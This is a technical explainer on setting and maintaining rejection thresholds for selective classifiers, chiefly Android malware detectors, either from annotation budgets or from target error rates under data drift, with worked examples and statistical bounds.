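# Setting a rejection threshold from an annotation budget or a target error rate, and holding it while the data drift

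## What is a rejection threshold, and what is held fixed?

A rejection threshold is a cut-off on a classifier's uncertainty score. A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a set of classes, for example an Android app to "malware" or "benign". An ordinary classifier always answers, but a classifier with a reject option (many papers say "selective classifier") answers only when the uncertainty score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a human reviewer. The idea dates back to at least 1970, when Chow and Hellman each published on it, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021).

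Rejection suits work in which a mistake does more harm than a delay. A hospital can let software read the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to doctors, and a security company can quarantine a suspicious app until an analyst has checked it. The threshold is usually set to match either the number of cases the reviewers can label or the error rate the operator will tolerate among the cases the software decides. It is chosen using data from before deployment, but the data change afterwards.

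### Prediction, score and threshold

For each case $x$, the system produces a predicted class and an uncertainty score $u(x)$, which is higher when the prediction is more doubtful. Given a threshold $t$, the system accepts the prediction if $u(x) \le t$ and rejects it if $u(x) > t$, which divides the cases into an accepted set and a rejected set. A rejected prediction may well be right, in which case the reviewer spends time confirming it. A wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score is more dangerous. It is called a silent error because it stays in the accepted set, where no reviewer sees it.

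The score can be computed in many ways. For a neural network, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the highest class probability the network outputs, so a low maximum means high uncertainty. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes by a flat boundary, the score can be the distance to the boundary, and a short distance means high uncertainty. Transcendent, a rejection system for malware detectors presented in *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), uses credibility, which is the share of known examples of the predicted class that are at least as untypical of that class as the new case. If only 2 in 100 known examples are, credibility is 0.02 and the prediction is a candidate for rejection.

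These scores do not all measure the same kind of doubt. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model is too simple to tell them apart, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. A class probability mostly reflects ambiguity, and it can be close to 1 for a case that resembles no training example. Distance from the training data measures novelty but not overlap between the classes.

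The score does not have to be a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask only that it rank the cases, ideally with wrong predictions ranked as more doubtful than right ones. If an engineer doubles every score and the threshold, the accepted set stays the same. A threshold of 0.3 therefore has meaning only for a particular score computed from a particular model.

### Coverage, accepted-set error and the curve that joins them

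Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Take $n$ cases with scores $u_i$, predicted classes $\hat{y}_i$ and true classes $y_i$. Then

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : u_i \le t\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accepted-set error}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : u_i \le t \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \ne y_i\}}{\#\{i : u_i \le t\}}.$$

Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier decides by itself. Accepted-set error, called selective risk in the literature, is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Theoretical papers define both as expected values over the distribution the cases come from, and the counts above estimate them from one batch. Anyone with the scores can compute coverage, but accepted-set error also requires the true classes, which someone has to determine.

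A small example makes the two quantities concrete. A classifier receives 5,000 cases a month, and its scores fall into three bands:

| Band | Cases | Error rate in the band | Wrong predictions | Coverage if this band and those above it are accepted | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 4,000 (80%) | 1% | 40 | 80% | 1.0% |
| Middle | 600 (12%) | 5% | 30 | 92% | 1.5% |
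| Low confidence | 400 (8%) | 30% | 120 | 100% | 3.8% |

The error rates are fictional, but the volume is realistic. In the main Android data used in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025), between about 1,700 and 5,600 apps arrive each month.

Without rejection, the classifier makes 190 mistakes a month, an error rate of 3.8%. If the threshold lies between the middle and low bands, reviewers receive 400 cases, of which 120 have wrong predictions. The 4,600 accepted cases contain 70 silent errors, or 1.5%. The operator therefore sends 8% of the cases to reviewers and removes 63% of the mistakes. If the middle band also goes to reviewers, they check 600 more cases and catch only 30 more mistakes. That is one for every 20 cases, compared with almost one in three in the low band.

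The risk-coverage curve plots accepted-set error against coverage as $t$ runs through all its possible values. In the example, the error stays at 1% up to 80% coverage, rises slowly to 1.5% at 92%, and then rises steeply to 3.8% at full coverage. This shape assumes that errors are spread evenly within each band. At 96% coverage, for example, half of the low band is accepted, which gives 130 errors among 4,800 cases, or 2.7%. The curve always ends at the overall error rate, because no cases are rejected at full coverage.

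The rest of the curve's shape depends on the error ranking, which is how well the score puts wrong predictions above right ones. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat line at 3.8%, because rejecting at random doesn't change the error rate. A perfect score would place all 190 wrong predictions at the doubtful end, and the curve would stay at zero until coverage reached 96.2%. Real scores usually give a curve between these two. Accepting another group of cases raises the accepted-set error only if that group's error rate is above the current average, so a score that ranks badly can make the curve fall where it should rise.

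Moving the threshold selects a different point on this curve. The curve changes only if the model, the score or the data change.

Choosing a point on the curve is a separate decision. Chow's rule rejects a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the cutoff is a 10% chance of error, so the rule rejects the low band of the example (30%) and accepts the middle one (5%). Geifman and El-Yaniv object that in many applications nobody can put a sensible figure on these costs. The alternative is to fix either coverage or accepted-set error and read the other off the curve.

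### The timeline, and the parts that can stay frozen

Such a system goes through three stages. In training, the developers fit the model to labelled cases. In calibration, they run the model on further cases, record the scores, and choose the threshold. The model should not have trained on these cases, because models tend to look more confident and more accurate on examples they have already fitted. In deployment, new cases arrive without labels, and the threshold determines which ones are rejected. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes the standard procedure for a given model and score as computing scores and errors on a small calibration set, setting the threshold to meet a coverage or error target, and then deploying. In the Android study by Herzog and colleagues, the labelled apps of 2021 are used for training, January to June 2022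 is the first calibration phase, and the simulated deployment runs month by month from July 2022 to December 2024.

"Frozen" can refer to three different things in this set-up, and papers do not always make clear which they mean.

The model produces the predictions. Updating it means retraining, which normally takes new labels.

The score ranks the predictions, and developers can replace it without changing any prediction. Herzog and colleagues do this with CADE, a drift-detection method for malware classifiers. They rank the same predictions twice, once by each app's distance from the typical members of the known classes and once by the class probability. The classifier makes the same mistakes under both rankings, but reviewers receive different ones.

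The threshold cuts the ranking. Changing it affects neither the predictions nor the scores, and it takes seconds.

The three choices are separate, but their effects interact. The system computes the score from the model, so retraining shifts the scores, and an unchanged threshold may then reject a different share of cases. Credibility also depends on the stored examples with which the system compares each new case. Freezing the threshold while retraining the model every month therefore differs from freezing the whole system. Barbero and colleagues train and calibrate on apps from 2014 and then leave the whole system unchanged until the end of 2018. Herzog and colleagues retrain the model every month on a few hundred new labels and reset the threshold every month from recent unlabelled scores, but keep the score formula fixed.

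Freezing the threshold fixes a score value. The number of cases above that value and the number of mistakes below it still depend on the incoming data, so the operator does not directly fix coverage or accepted-set error in either design.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change in those data over time. Barbero and colleagues classify drift by which part of the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ changes, where $p(x, y)$ is the probability of seeing input $x$ together with true class $y$.

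**The inputs change** when $p(x)$ moves, which statisticians call covariate shift. Android apps call functions of the operating system, and malware detectors often use these calls as features. When Google updates the system, developers start using new functions and drop old ones, so the frequencies of the calls change even among harmless apps. *LAMDA* (2025), which presents a collection of more than a million Android apps for research on drift, lists such updates among the causes of drift, along with developers' changing habits and, above all, adaptation by malware authors.

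**The class proportions $p(y)$ change.** The security company Kaspersky counted 815,735 new malicious or unwanted Android packages in 2025, nearly a third fewer than in the year before. But the number of new banking Trojans, which steal logins for financial services, rose by 271% to 255,090, according to Kaspersky's *The number of Trojan banker attacks on smartphones increased by 56%* (2026). For a classifier that sorts these packages by type, banking Trojans therefore grew from roughly 6% of arrivals to 31% within a year.

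**The labels that go with the inputs change** when $p(y \mid x)$ moves. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks exactly like benign software in the features the detector uses. Inputs that used to be benign are now sometimes malware. In the pure form of this drift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, so a frozen model gives the same distribution of scores and the threshold rejects the same share of cases. The accepted-set error still goes up, and only labels can reveal the increase.

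In practice the three kinds of change occur together. More malware in the stream also means more of the features typical of malware, so a change in class proportions normally changes the inputs too. Barbero and colleagues add that it can be extremely hard to work out how much of the extra error each kind of change causes, which is why security researchers tend to call all of it "concept drift". Statisticians use that term only for changes in $p(y \mid x)$. "Label shift" usually means a change in class proportions, but Liang and colleagues use it for cases whose true class did not exist in the training data.

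### Why labels are scarce

All this would be a minor problem if true labels arrived with the cases. In some fields they nearly do. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) points out that anyone who can read can label a text, but labelling malware takes an expert because malware is technical and built to deceive. The expert can take the program apart by hand or run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and watch what it does. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that neither method scales.

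Kaspersky counted more than 2,200 new packages a day in 2025. Miller and colleagues gave their system a budget of 80 expert reviews a day. Barbero and colleagues later cite that figure as an estimate of what an average company can label, but it was a simulation setting, so it is weak evidence about real staffing. Budgets in research on Android detectors are often much smaller. Herzog and colleagues, for example, use 50 to 400 labels a month.

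Antivirus scanners are a cheaper source of labels, but their verdicts take time to settle. Miller and colleagues found that, among programs scanned more than once in their data, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scans, while only 0.25% lost at least five. New malware therefore often starts out labeled "benign", and the correction may come months after the threshold was applied.

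The reviewers' labels also come from an unrepresentative part of the stream, because reviewers see only the cases that the system flagged as doubtful. In the running example, they label the 400 cases in the low band each month and find 120 mistakes. They cannot tell from these labels whether the other 4,600 cases still contain 70 mistakes or now contain 300.

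## How is a threshold computed from an annotation budget?

An operator can compute a threshold from an annotation budget without labels. The budget limits how many cases go to reviewers, and only a case's score determines whether it is sent. The operator therefore takes the scores of recent cases and finds the threshold that would have sent reviewers as many of them as the budget allows. This threshold is a quantile of the scores, which is a value with a fixed share of the data above it.

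### The quantile rule

Suppose the calibration phase lasts $W$ months and yields $N$ scores, and the quota is $\rho$ rejections a month. Sorted from most to least doubtful, the scores are $u_{(1)} \ge u_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge u_{(N)}$. The threshold and the rejection rate are then

$$t = u_{(W\rho)}, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \frac{W\rho}{N}.$$

The running example has 5,000 cases a month, so six months of calibration give 30,000 scores. A quota of 400 a month allows 6 × 400 = 2,400 rejections over that period. The threshold is therefore the 2,400th largest score, and the rejection rate is 2,400 out of 30,000, or 8%. This puts the threshold at the border between the middle and low-confidence bands. (Strictly, a case that scores exactly $t$ stays in the accepted set, so the rule rejects 2,399 cases.)

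Herzog and colleagues use this rule with a window of six months. The quota holds only on average over the window, so one month could have produced 250 rejections and another 550.

A threshold chosen by some other criterion does not limit how many items need annotation. In one test, *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of how Android malware detectors age, set the threshold at the third quartile of the probabilities attached to the detectors' known wrong predictions. About 3,000 apps arrived each month for two years, of which one detector rejected roughly 430 a month and another 150. When the researchers retrained the second detector on a set that was half malware, its rejections rose to about 1,000 a month under the same criterion.

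### Sampling error without drift

Even if the data never change, few months will bring exactly 400 rejections. If each of 5,000 cases independently has an 8% chance of scoring above the threshold, the monthly count follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{5000 \times 0.08 \times 0.92} \approx 19.$$

The threshold is also an estimate, because a different six months of data would have given a slightly different value. The share of future cases above it has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92 / 30000}$, or 0.16 percentage points, which is 8 cases in a month of 5,000. This error is independent of the random variation in the monthly count, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation is about 21 cases. In 19 months out of 20, the count should fall between roughly 360 and 440.

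Calibrating on one month instead of six would raise the threshold error to 19 cases and the total error to 27. A window longer than six months would reduce the total only slightly, because the monthly scatter of 19 cases remains. That scatter averages out over a year, but an 8-case error in a frozen threshold recurs every month in the same direction.

The quota is thus a target for the average, and about half of all months will exceed it. If the reviewers cannot handle more than 400 cases a month, a quota of about 365 keeps the chance of exceeding that limit in any one month below 5%.

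These figures assume that cases are independent, which is optimistic for malware because attackers often release many variants of the same program, and similar programs tend to get similar scores. If cases came in groups of ten that all landed on the same side of the threshold, the monthly scatter would be 61 instead of 19. Drift can add far more. Even with monthly re-calibration, the median score among those Herzog and colleagues tested typically missed its quota of 400 cases by about 150.

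### Guaranteed coverage

Some operators want a guarantee and not just a correct average. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method for this that also needs only unlabelled cases. The operator chooses a target coverage $c^*$ and a small failure probability $\delta$, and the method searches a sample of $m$ cases for a threshold $t$ with

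$$\Pr\{\text{coverage}(t) < c^*\} < \delta.$$

Coverage is here the expected value over future cases, and the probability refers to the luck of the draw in the calibration sample.

For one given threshold, the calculation starts from the number $a$ of calibration cases that the system accepts. The lower bound on coverage is the smallest $b$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{a} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} \le 1-\delta.$$

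The left side is the probability of seeing at most $a$ accepted cases if the true coverage were $b$. If the true coverage were lower than this bound, the probability of seeing this many accepted cases or more would be at most roughly $\delta$.

The operator does not know the right threshold beforehand, and each threshold tried is another chance for a bound to fail, so the method limits the number of attempts by using binary search. It sorts the cases by confidence, computes the bound at the middle case, moves up or down depending on whether the bound exceeds the target, and keeps halving the remaining range. For 30,000 cases this takes 15 steps. Each step uses $\delta/15$ in place of $\delta$, so the chance that any of the 15 bounds fails stays below $\delta$.

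In the running example, guaranteeing 92% coverage with $\delta$ = 1% requires a threshold that accepts about 92.5% of the calibration cases. This lowers the expected number of rejections from 400 to about 375 a month, so about 25 fewer cases are reviewed. The difference shrinks with more data. In an experiment with 49,000 photographs, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that the bounds and target coverages were essentially identical.

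The proof assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from a single distribution and that future cases come from the same one. The model and the score must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration sample. Even then, the guarantee covers the long-run share of accepted cases, not the count in any one month. If 375 rejections are expected each month, random variation will push the count above 400 in about one month in ten. The bound does not limit how many accepted predictions are wrong. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use it mainly to detect changes in the data.

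### Counts, ties and classes

A fixed threshold rejects a steady share of cases if the score distribution stays the same, but reviewers have time for a steady number. The difference matters when arrivals vary. In the main data of Herzog and colleagues, arrivals fall from about 5,600 apps a month to 1,700. A threshold that rejects 8% would send reviewers 448 apps in the busiest month and 136 in the quietest. Sending them 400 every month would require raising the rejection rate from 7% to 24%. Herzog and colleagues calculate that a constant rate would leave reviewers about 100 cases a month short of the quota on average, even if the scores did not change.

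The quantile rule implicitly assumes that next month will bring as many cases as the average month in the window. An operator with a better forecast can use that instead. If 3,000 cases are likely instead of 5,000, a quota of 400 corresponds to 13.3%, and the threshold becomes the 4,000th largest of the 30,000 calibration scores. The reviewers then stay busy, but their average review is less useful. In the running example, only 240 of the 3,000 cases would be in the low-confidence band, and the other 160 reviews would go to the middle band, where one prediction in 20 is wrong.

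Miller and colleagues set their review budget as a fixed percentage of the new programs in each retraining period, so their figure of 80 reviews a day is an average. This suits a company that can move staff between tasks, but a team of fixed size needs a budget set as a fixed number of reviews.

**Tied scores.** The quantile rule can miss the quota when many cases share a score. Suppose the cases ranked 2,001 to 5,000 in the calibration data all have the same score. The 2,400th largest score is in this block, which no threshold can split. Rejecting only the cases above the block gives 333 rejections a month, and rejecting the block as well gives 833. The operator can restore the quota by rejecting each case in the block with a probability of 13%, but this ignores any difference in risk within the block. A finer score is better if one exists.

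Ties can come from rounding, when a neural network's class probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer stores different values as the same number. To avoid this, Herzog and colleagues compute uncertainty from the network's raw outputs where these are available. They also flag results when ties make the threshold miss its quota by more than 25% on average within the calibration windows. For CADE's class probabilities, the miss was 49% at a quota of 400. Drift did not cause this miss, because it was measured on the same data used to set the threshold.

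Credibility has ties for another reason. Every case stranger than all the known examples gets the lowest possible value, so the ties are at the doubtful end, where the threshold has to go. This may explain why one credibility score in the study, which compared new apps with a fifth of the labelled ones, failed the 25% check on an older Android dataset at a quota of 50. A version that took the median of five such comparisons passed.

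**One threshold or one per predicted class.** A single threshold can reject mostly apps from one predicted class, because scores may be distributed differently for apps predicted "malware" and apps predicted "benign". An operator can instead divide the quota between the two classes, which still requires no labels because it uses only the system's predictions. If 400 of the 5,000 monthly cases are predicted malware, the operator could reserve 100 reviews for them and 300 for the rest. The thresholds would then be the 600th largest of 2,400 scores and the 1,800th largest of 27,600.

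Choosing a good split is harder, but labels help. Transcendent, the system of Barbero and colleagues, searches labelled calibration data for the pair of thresholds that gives the best F1 on accepted cases while rejecting less than 15% of all cases. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. Herzog and colleagues use one threshold for both classes and no labels. They warn that if the score rates borderline malware detections as the least certain, the threshold will withhold correct detections along with mistakes.

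### Deciding on arrival or at the end of the month

With a threshold, the system decides each case as soon as it arrives. The alternative is to wait until the end of the month, rank all the cases by score and give reviewers the top 400. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) select apps for labelling this way in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. This method meets the budget exactly, even if the scores or the number of arrivals change, and it needs no threshold.

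Ranking apps at the end of the month delays decisions. An app that arrives on the first waits about four weeks for its rank. In the meantime, the system must either act on a prediction that may turn out to be among the most doubtful or hold back all the apps. The delay matters little for retraining a model once a month, but it makes the method unsuitable for quarantine, because a user who wants to install an app needs a decision immediately.

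A fixed threshold and a month-end ranking also differ when the number of doubtful cases changes. Suppose reviewers can check 400 cases a month, and 700 cases score above the old threshold in one month. With the threshold, the system withholds all 700 predictions, and 300 of them stay in quarantine because the reviewers have no time left. With the ranking, reviewers check the 400 most doubtful cases, and the system's predictions for the other 300 are accepted without review. If only 150 cases score above the threshold in a quiet month, reviewers using the threshold check just those 150, while reviewers using the ranking also check 250 clearer cases.

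Ranking cases every day is a compromise. A quota of 400 a month allows about 13 reviews a day out of 167 cases, and no case waits longer than a day. But the number of doubtful cases varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 even without drift, so some miss review when there are many, and clearer cases fill the quota when there are few.

### Rejected cases and labelled cases

Reviewers can use the same budget to decide the cases that the system withheld or to label cases for the next round of training. Choosing cases for their value in training is called active learning, and the most doubtful cases are natural candidates. However, the best cases to label may not be the ones that most need a human decision. For example, a hundred near-copies of one doubtful app all need a decision, but after the first few, their labels probably improve the model little.

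Miller and colleagues give a reason to separate the jobs. Their system labels every unreviewed program "benign" for training unless antivirus scanners or its own model confidently flag it as malware, so a review changes the training data only if it finds malware. They therefore send reviewers the programs that look most malicious among those not flagged, rather than those closest to the decision boundary. With 80 reviews a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their full method detected 17 percentage points more malware than a system that reviewed the most uncertain programs. They used the reviewers' labels only for training, and the model made the final decisions.

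*TESSERACT* counts labels and quarantined apps separately. For one detector, labelling 1% of the apps each month took 709 labels over two years and raised the average F1 over that period from 0.58 to 0.71. Rejection without retraining put 10,283 apps in quarantine and raised the average F1 to 0.72, but only for the apps that remained.

In the simulation by Herzog and colleagues, the rejection quota equals the labelling budget, but the rejected apps need not be the ones labelled. The model trains on the 400 apps labelled at the end of each month, and rejection doesn't affect its training. The two sets may overlap heavily when the same score selects both. If they didn't overlap at all, people would have to examine 800 apps a month on a "budget of 400". An operator who wants people to label apps and also review the rejected ones has to count every app in either set, with shared apps counted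 once.

### Where the budget figures come from

*TESSERACT* cites 80 reviews a day as an average company's capacity, a figure taken from a simulation by Miller and colleagues. They tested several budgets, using a simulated reviewer that supplied the labels antivirus scanners settled on months later. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the system detected 72% of malware with no reviews, 77% with 10 a day and 89% with 80, and the gains began to level off at around 80. The figure of 80 therefore describes how many daily reviews were useful for that dataset.

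The monthly budgets in Android research are conventions too. Chen and colleagues tune their system with 50 labels a month and report their main result with 200. They also simulate their analysts, using labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. Herzog and colleagues take their range of 50 to 400 labels from this work and two later systems.

There is little evidence about how long reviews take. *Network-based Analysis and Classification of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019) reports that analysts at the internet company Verisign needed more than ten hours on average to characterise a previously unseen malware sample by hand. *MOTIF* (2021), which presents a collection of labelled malware, also gives an average of ten hours but takes it from earlier work, so the two figures may not be independent. At ten hours each, 50 cases a month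 would occupy about three full-time analysts, 400 a month would occupy 25, and 80 a day would occupy 100. The larger budgets are plausible only if most reviews are much quicker than a full analysis, which may well be the case because deciding whether an app is malicious takes less work than finding out everything it does.

Rejection rates from research datasets are even harder to transfer than counts. Miller and colleagues worked with a sample of roughly 1,200 programs a day, so 80 reviews covered about 7% of them. The antivirus company McAfee was receiving more than 300,000 programs a day at the time, of which 80 reviews would have covered less than 0.03%. An operator can get a more useful figure by dividing the reviewers' available hours by the time a typical doubtful case takes. For example, three analysts with 160 hours each per month can handle 400 cases a month if a review takes 72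 minutes.

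## How is a threshold computed from a target error rate?

To set a threshold from a target error rate, for example 1.5% wrong among the accepted cases, an operator needs labelled cases, because the operator cannot tell from the scores alone which accepted predictions are wrong. The operator then looks for the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate within the target, since a looser threshold leaves fewer cases for reviewers.

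Reviewers' routine labels are not enough, because they cover only rejected cases. The operator therefore also pays people to label a random sample of all incoming cases, including the easy ones. In the running example, 98.5% of the labels in the accepted set would only confirm the classifier's prediction.

### Why the observed error is too optimistic

The simplest method is to sort the labelled sample by uncertainty and loosen the threshold until the error rate among the accepted cases just meets the target. The true error rate at that threshold is often higher, partly by chance. For example, if a threshold has a true error rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 accepted cases will have an error rate of 1.5% or less about 15% of the time.

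The search adds to the problem, because it compares many thresholds and favours those where the sample happens to contain few mistakes. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, call this a winner's curse. They study auditors who want to refute a vendor's claim that some acceptance rule meets a standard, and they show that the bias grows with the variety of rules available. Choosing a single cut-off on a single score involves little variety, so the bias should be modest.

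*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested the simple method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 1,000 labelled images. The error averaged 4.5% for a target of 5% and 9.7% for a target of 10%. On a harder set of competition mathematics problems, with 300 labels, one model's error averaged 6.0% for a target of 5%.

However, these are averages over many repetitions, and an operator calibrates only once. A method that hits the target on average will exceed it in roughly half of all calibrations, so the operator needs a safety margin to be fairly sure of staying below it.

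### An upper bound from the binomial distribution

The binomial distribution gives the size of that margin. Take one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and suppose $e$ of $n$ accepted cases are wrong. The upper bound has the same form as the lower bound on coverage, but it counts mistakes instead of accepted cases. It is the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

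where $\delta$ is again the failure probability. If the true error rate were above $b$, the chance of seeing $e$ or fewer mistakes would be below $\delta$. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and statistical software computes it as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $e+1$ and $n-e$.

With 12 errors in 1,000 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 1.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.9%. The operator can certify a 2% target with this sample, but not a 1.5% target.

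If the sample contains no errors at all, the equation shrinks to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For a target of 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, the smallest sufficient $n$ is 299, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Each observed mistake raises the requirement:

| Errors among the accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to certify 1% at 95% | Observed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.4% |
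| 6 | 1,182 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.6% |

The number of labels needed depends mostly on the gap between the true error and the target. In the running example, a threshold that accepts only the high-confidence band has a true error of 1%. To certify that it meets a target of 1.5%, the operator needs about 1,700 labelled accepted cases with no more than 17 mistakes. Reviewers who label 400 cases a month would need more than four months to label that many, and about four samples in ten would still contain too many mistakes to pass. A threshold whose true error is exactly 1.5% would pass at most one time in 20, however large the sample.

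### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The bound above holds for one threshold chosen in advance. Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), the algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv, extends it to a search. The operator supplies $m$ labelled cases, a target error $r^*$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence.
2. It places a trial threshold at the middle case and counts the accepted cases and the mistakes among them.
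3. It computes the binomial upper bound for these counts, using $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ is the number of steps.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, it moves to a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise it moves to a stricter one.
5. After $k$ steps it returns the last threshold and its bound.

As in the search for guaranteed coverage, dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps makes the guarantee hold for whichever trial threshold the operator ends up using. The last threshold tried may have missed the target, so the operator should check its bound and, if it did miss, go back to the loosest threshold that passed. If none passed, the only safe choice is to reject everything.

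Suppose the operator of the running example has 10,000 labelled cases, a target of 1.5% and $\delta$ = 5%, and that mistakes occur at their expected rates. The search takes 14 steps, each with a failure probability of 0.36%. The first trial accepts 5,000 cases with 50 mistakes, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate, so the search loosens the threshold. The second accepts 7,500 cases with 75 mistakes and also passes. The third accepts 8,750 cases, including some from the middle band, and its bound is 1.7%, so the search tightens the threshold again. It settles at about 8,300 accepted cases, or 83% coverage, where the observed error is 1.15%.

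With perfect knowledge, the operator could have accepted 92%. The margin therefore raises rejections from 400 to about 850 a month, even though 10,000 labels would take the reviewers 25 months.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had far more labels per decision. Their best-known result, from 2017, used about 25,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 network. A prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five top-ranked classes. For a target error rate of 2% and a failure probability of 0.1%, SGR computed a threshold that accepted 59% of the test images, and 1.89% of these were wrong. They reported 38 thresholds across six combinations of dataset, network and task, and the test error was below the computed bound every time. The thresholds within a combination shared the same data, so this is weaker evidence than 38 separate trials.

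With small samples, this approach can fail to find any acceptable threshold. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, applied binomial bounds to seven language models solving school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems each. A score predicted whether each solution was correct, and the method accepted those that scored above a threshold. Balaji allowed up to 20 candidate thresholds and a failure probability of 10%. Under these settings, certifying a 10% error rate takes at least 51 accepted solutions with no mistakes, compared with 22 for one threshold fixed in advance. When the target was three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, the method found no acceptable threshold in at least 90% of calibrations for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score.

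### When a stricter threshold raises the error

SGR's halving search relies on stricter thresholds giving lower error rates among accepted cases, which may not hold where the score ranks cases badly. Suppose 1,000 accepted cases contain 10 mistakes, and the operator rejects the 200 most doubtful ones. If only one of those 200 is wrong, 9 mistakes remain among 800 cases, and the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%. This can happen when a classifier is very confident in its wrong predictions for a whole malware family.

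The upper bound can rise even if the ranking is good, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer cases to count. With 5,000 labels instead of 10,000, the search in the running example finds no threshold that meets the target. The first threshold it tries accepts 2,500 cases with 25 mistakes, which gives a bound of 1.7%. This is above the target, so the search moves to stricter thresholds. These all lie in the high-confidence band, where the error stays at 1% as the samples get smaller, so their bounds are even higher.

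A different order of testing avoids both this problem and the division of $\delta$. The operator lists the thresholds before looking at any labels, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. To certify a bad threshold by mistake, the procedure would have to pass the first bad one on the list, which has probability at most $\delta$. This is a version of Learn-then-Test. It doesn't require the error to fall steadily, but the starting point matters because the strictest threshold accepts too few cases to pass, so a list that begins there ends at once. In the running example with 5,000 labels, a list that starts at 80% coverage and then loosens would reach about 84%. Balaji starts at the smallest accepted set that could pass, and average coverage in the experiment above rises from 5% to 16%.

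*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds on average instead of with a stated probability. Conformal risk control methods choose a threshold so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a target $\alpha$. The original version works only if the loss never rises as the threshold tightens, and it can fail arbitrarily badly otherwise. For selective classification, Angelopoulos uses a loss of 0 for an accepted correct prediction, 1 for an accepted wrong one, and $\alpha$ for a rejection. The average loss is then at most $\alpha$ exactly when the error rate among accepted predictions is at most $\alpha$. But this loss can rise as the threshold tightens, because rejecting a correct prediction raises it from 0 to $\alpha$.

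His solution is to measure how much the chosen threshold depends on any single case. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one of $n+1$ cases is left out. The average error then exceeds the target by at most

$$\beta = \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

For a target of 10% and 1,000 labelled cases, each place adds about 0.18 percentage points to the excess error. $K$ is small if the observed error crosses the target once and steeply, as it does with a good ranking. If the error stays near the target over a wide range of thresholds, one case can shift the threshold far. In practice, Angelopoulos estimates the excess by resampling the labelled cases and runs the simple method with the target lowered by that amount.

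On ImageNet, with 1,000 labels and a target error rate of 10%, the estimated excess was 0.6 percentage points. The simple method's error rate was slightly above the target without the correction and slightly below it with the correction. Learn-then-Test accepted clearly fewer images than the simple method. The correction therefore reduces coverage only a little, but it controls the error rate only on average over many calibrations, and Angelopoulos has not yet proved that the resampling estimate is reliable.

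### Separate limits for each class

A low accepted-set error can hide a high error rate in the rarer class. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 apps in a month are malware, and all 70 silent errors are malicious apps that the system labeled benign. The accepted-set error is still 1.5%, but 14% of the malware is accepted as benign.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) describes a classifier that rejects as few cases as possible while keeping to a separate error limit for each of two classes. With a single malware score and limits of 5%, this gives two cut-offs. The lower is the score that 5% of malicious apps fall below, and the upper is the score that 5% of benign apps exceed. The system calls everything under the lower cut-off benign and everything over the upper one malware, and it rejects the cases in between. If the two classes'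 scores are far enough apart, the cut-offs meet and the system can decide every case.

These limits apply to mistakes as a share of all cases in the class, including the rejected ones. If reviewers received 120 of the 500 malicious apps, the 70 missed ones would still be 14% of the class, but 18% of the 380 that the system decided itself. An operator has to convert such a limit before comparing it with an accepted-set error.

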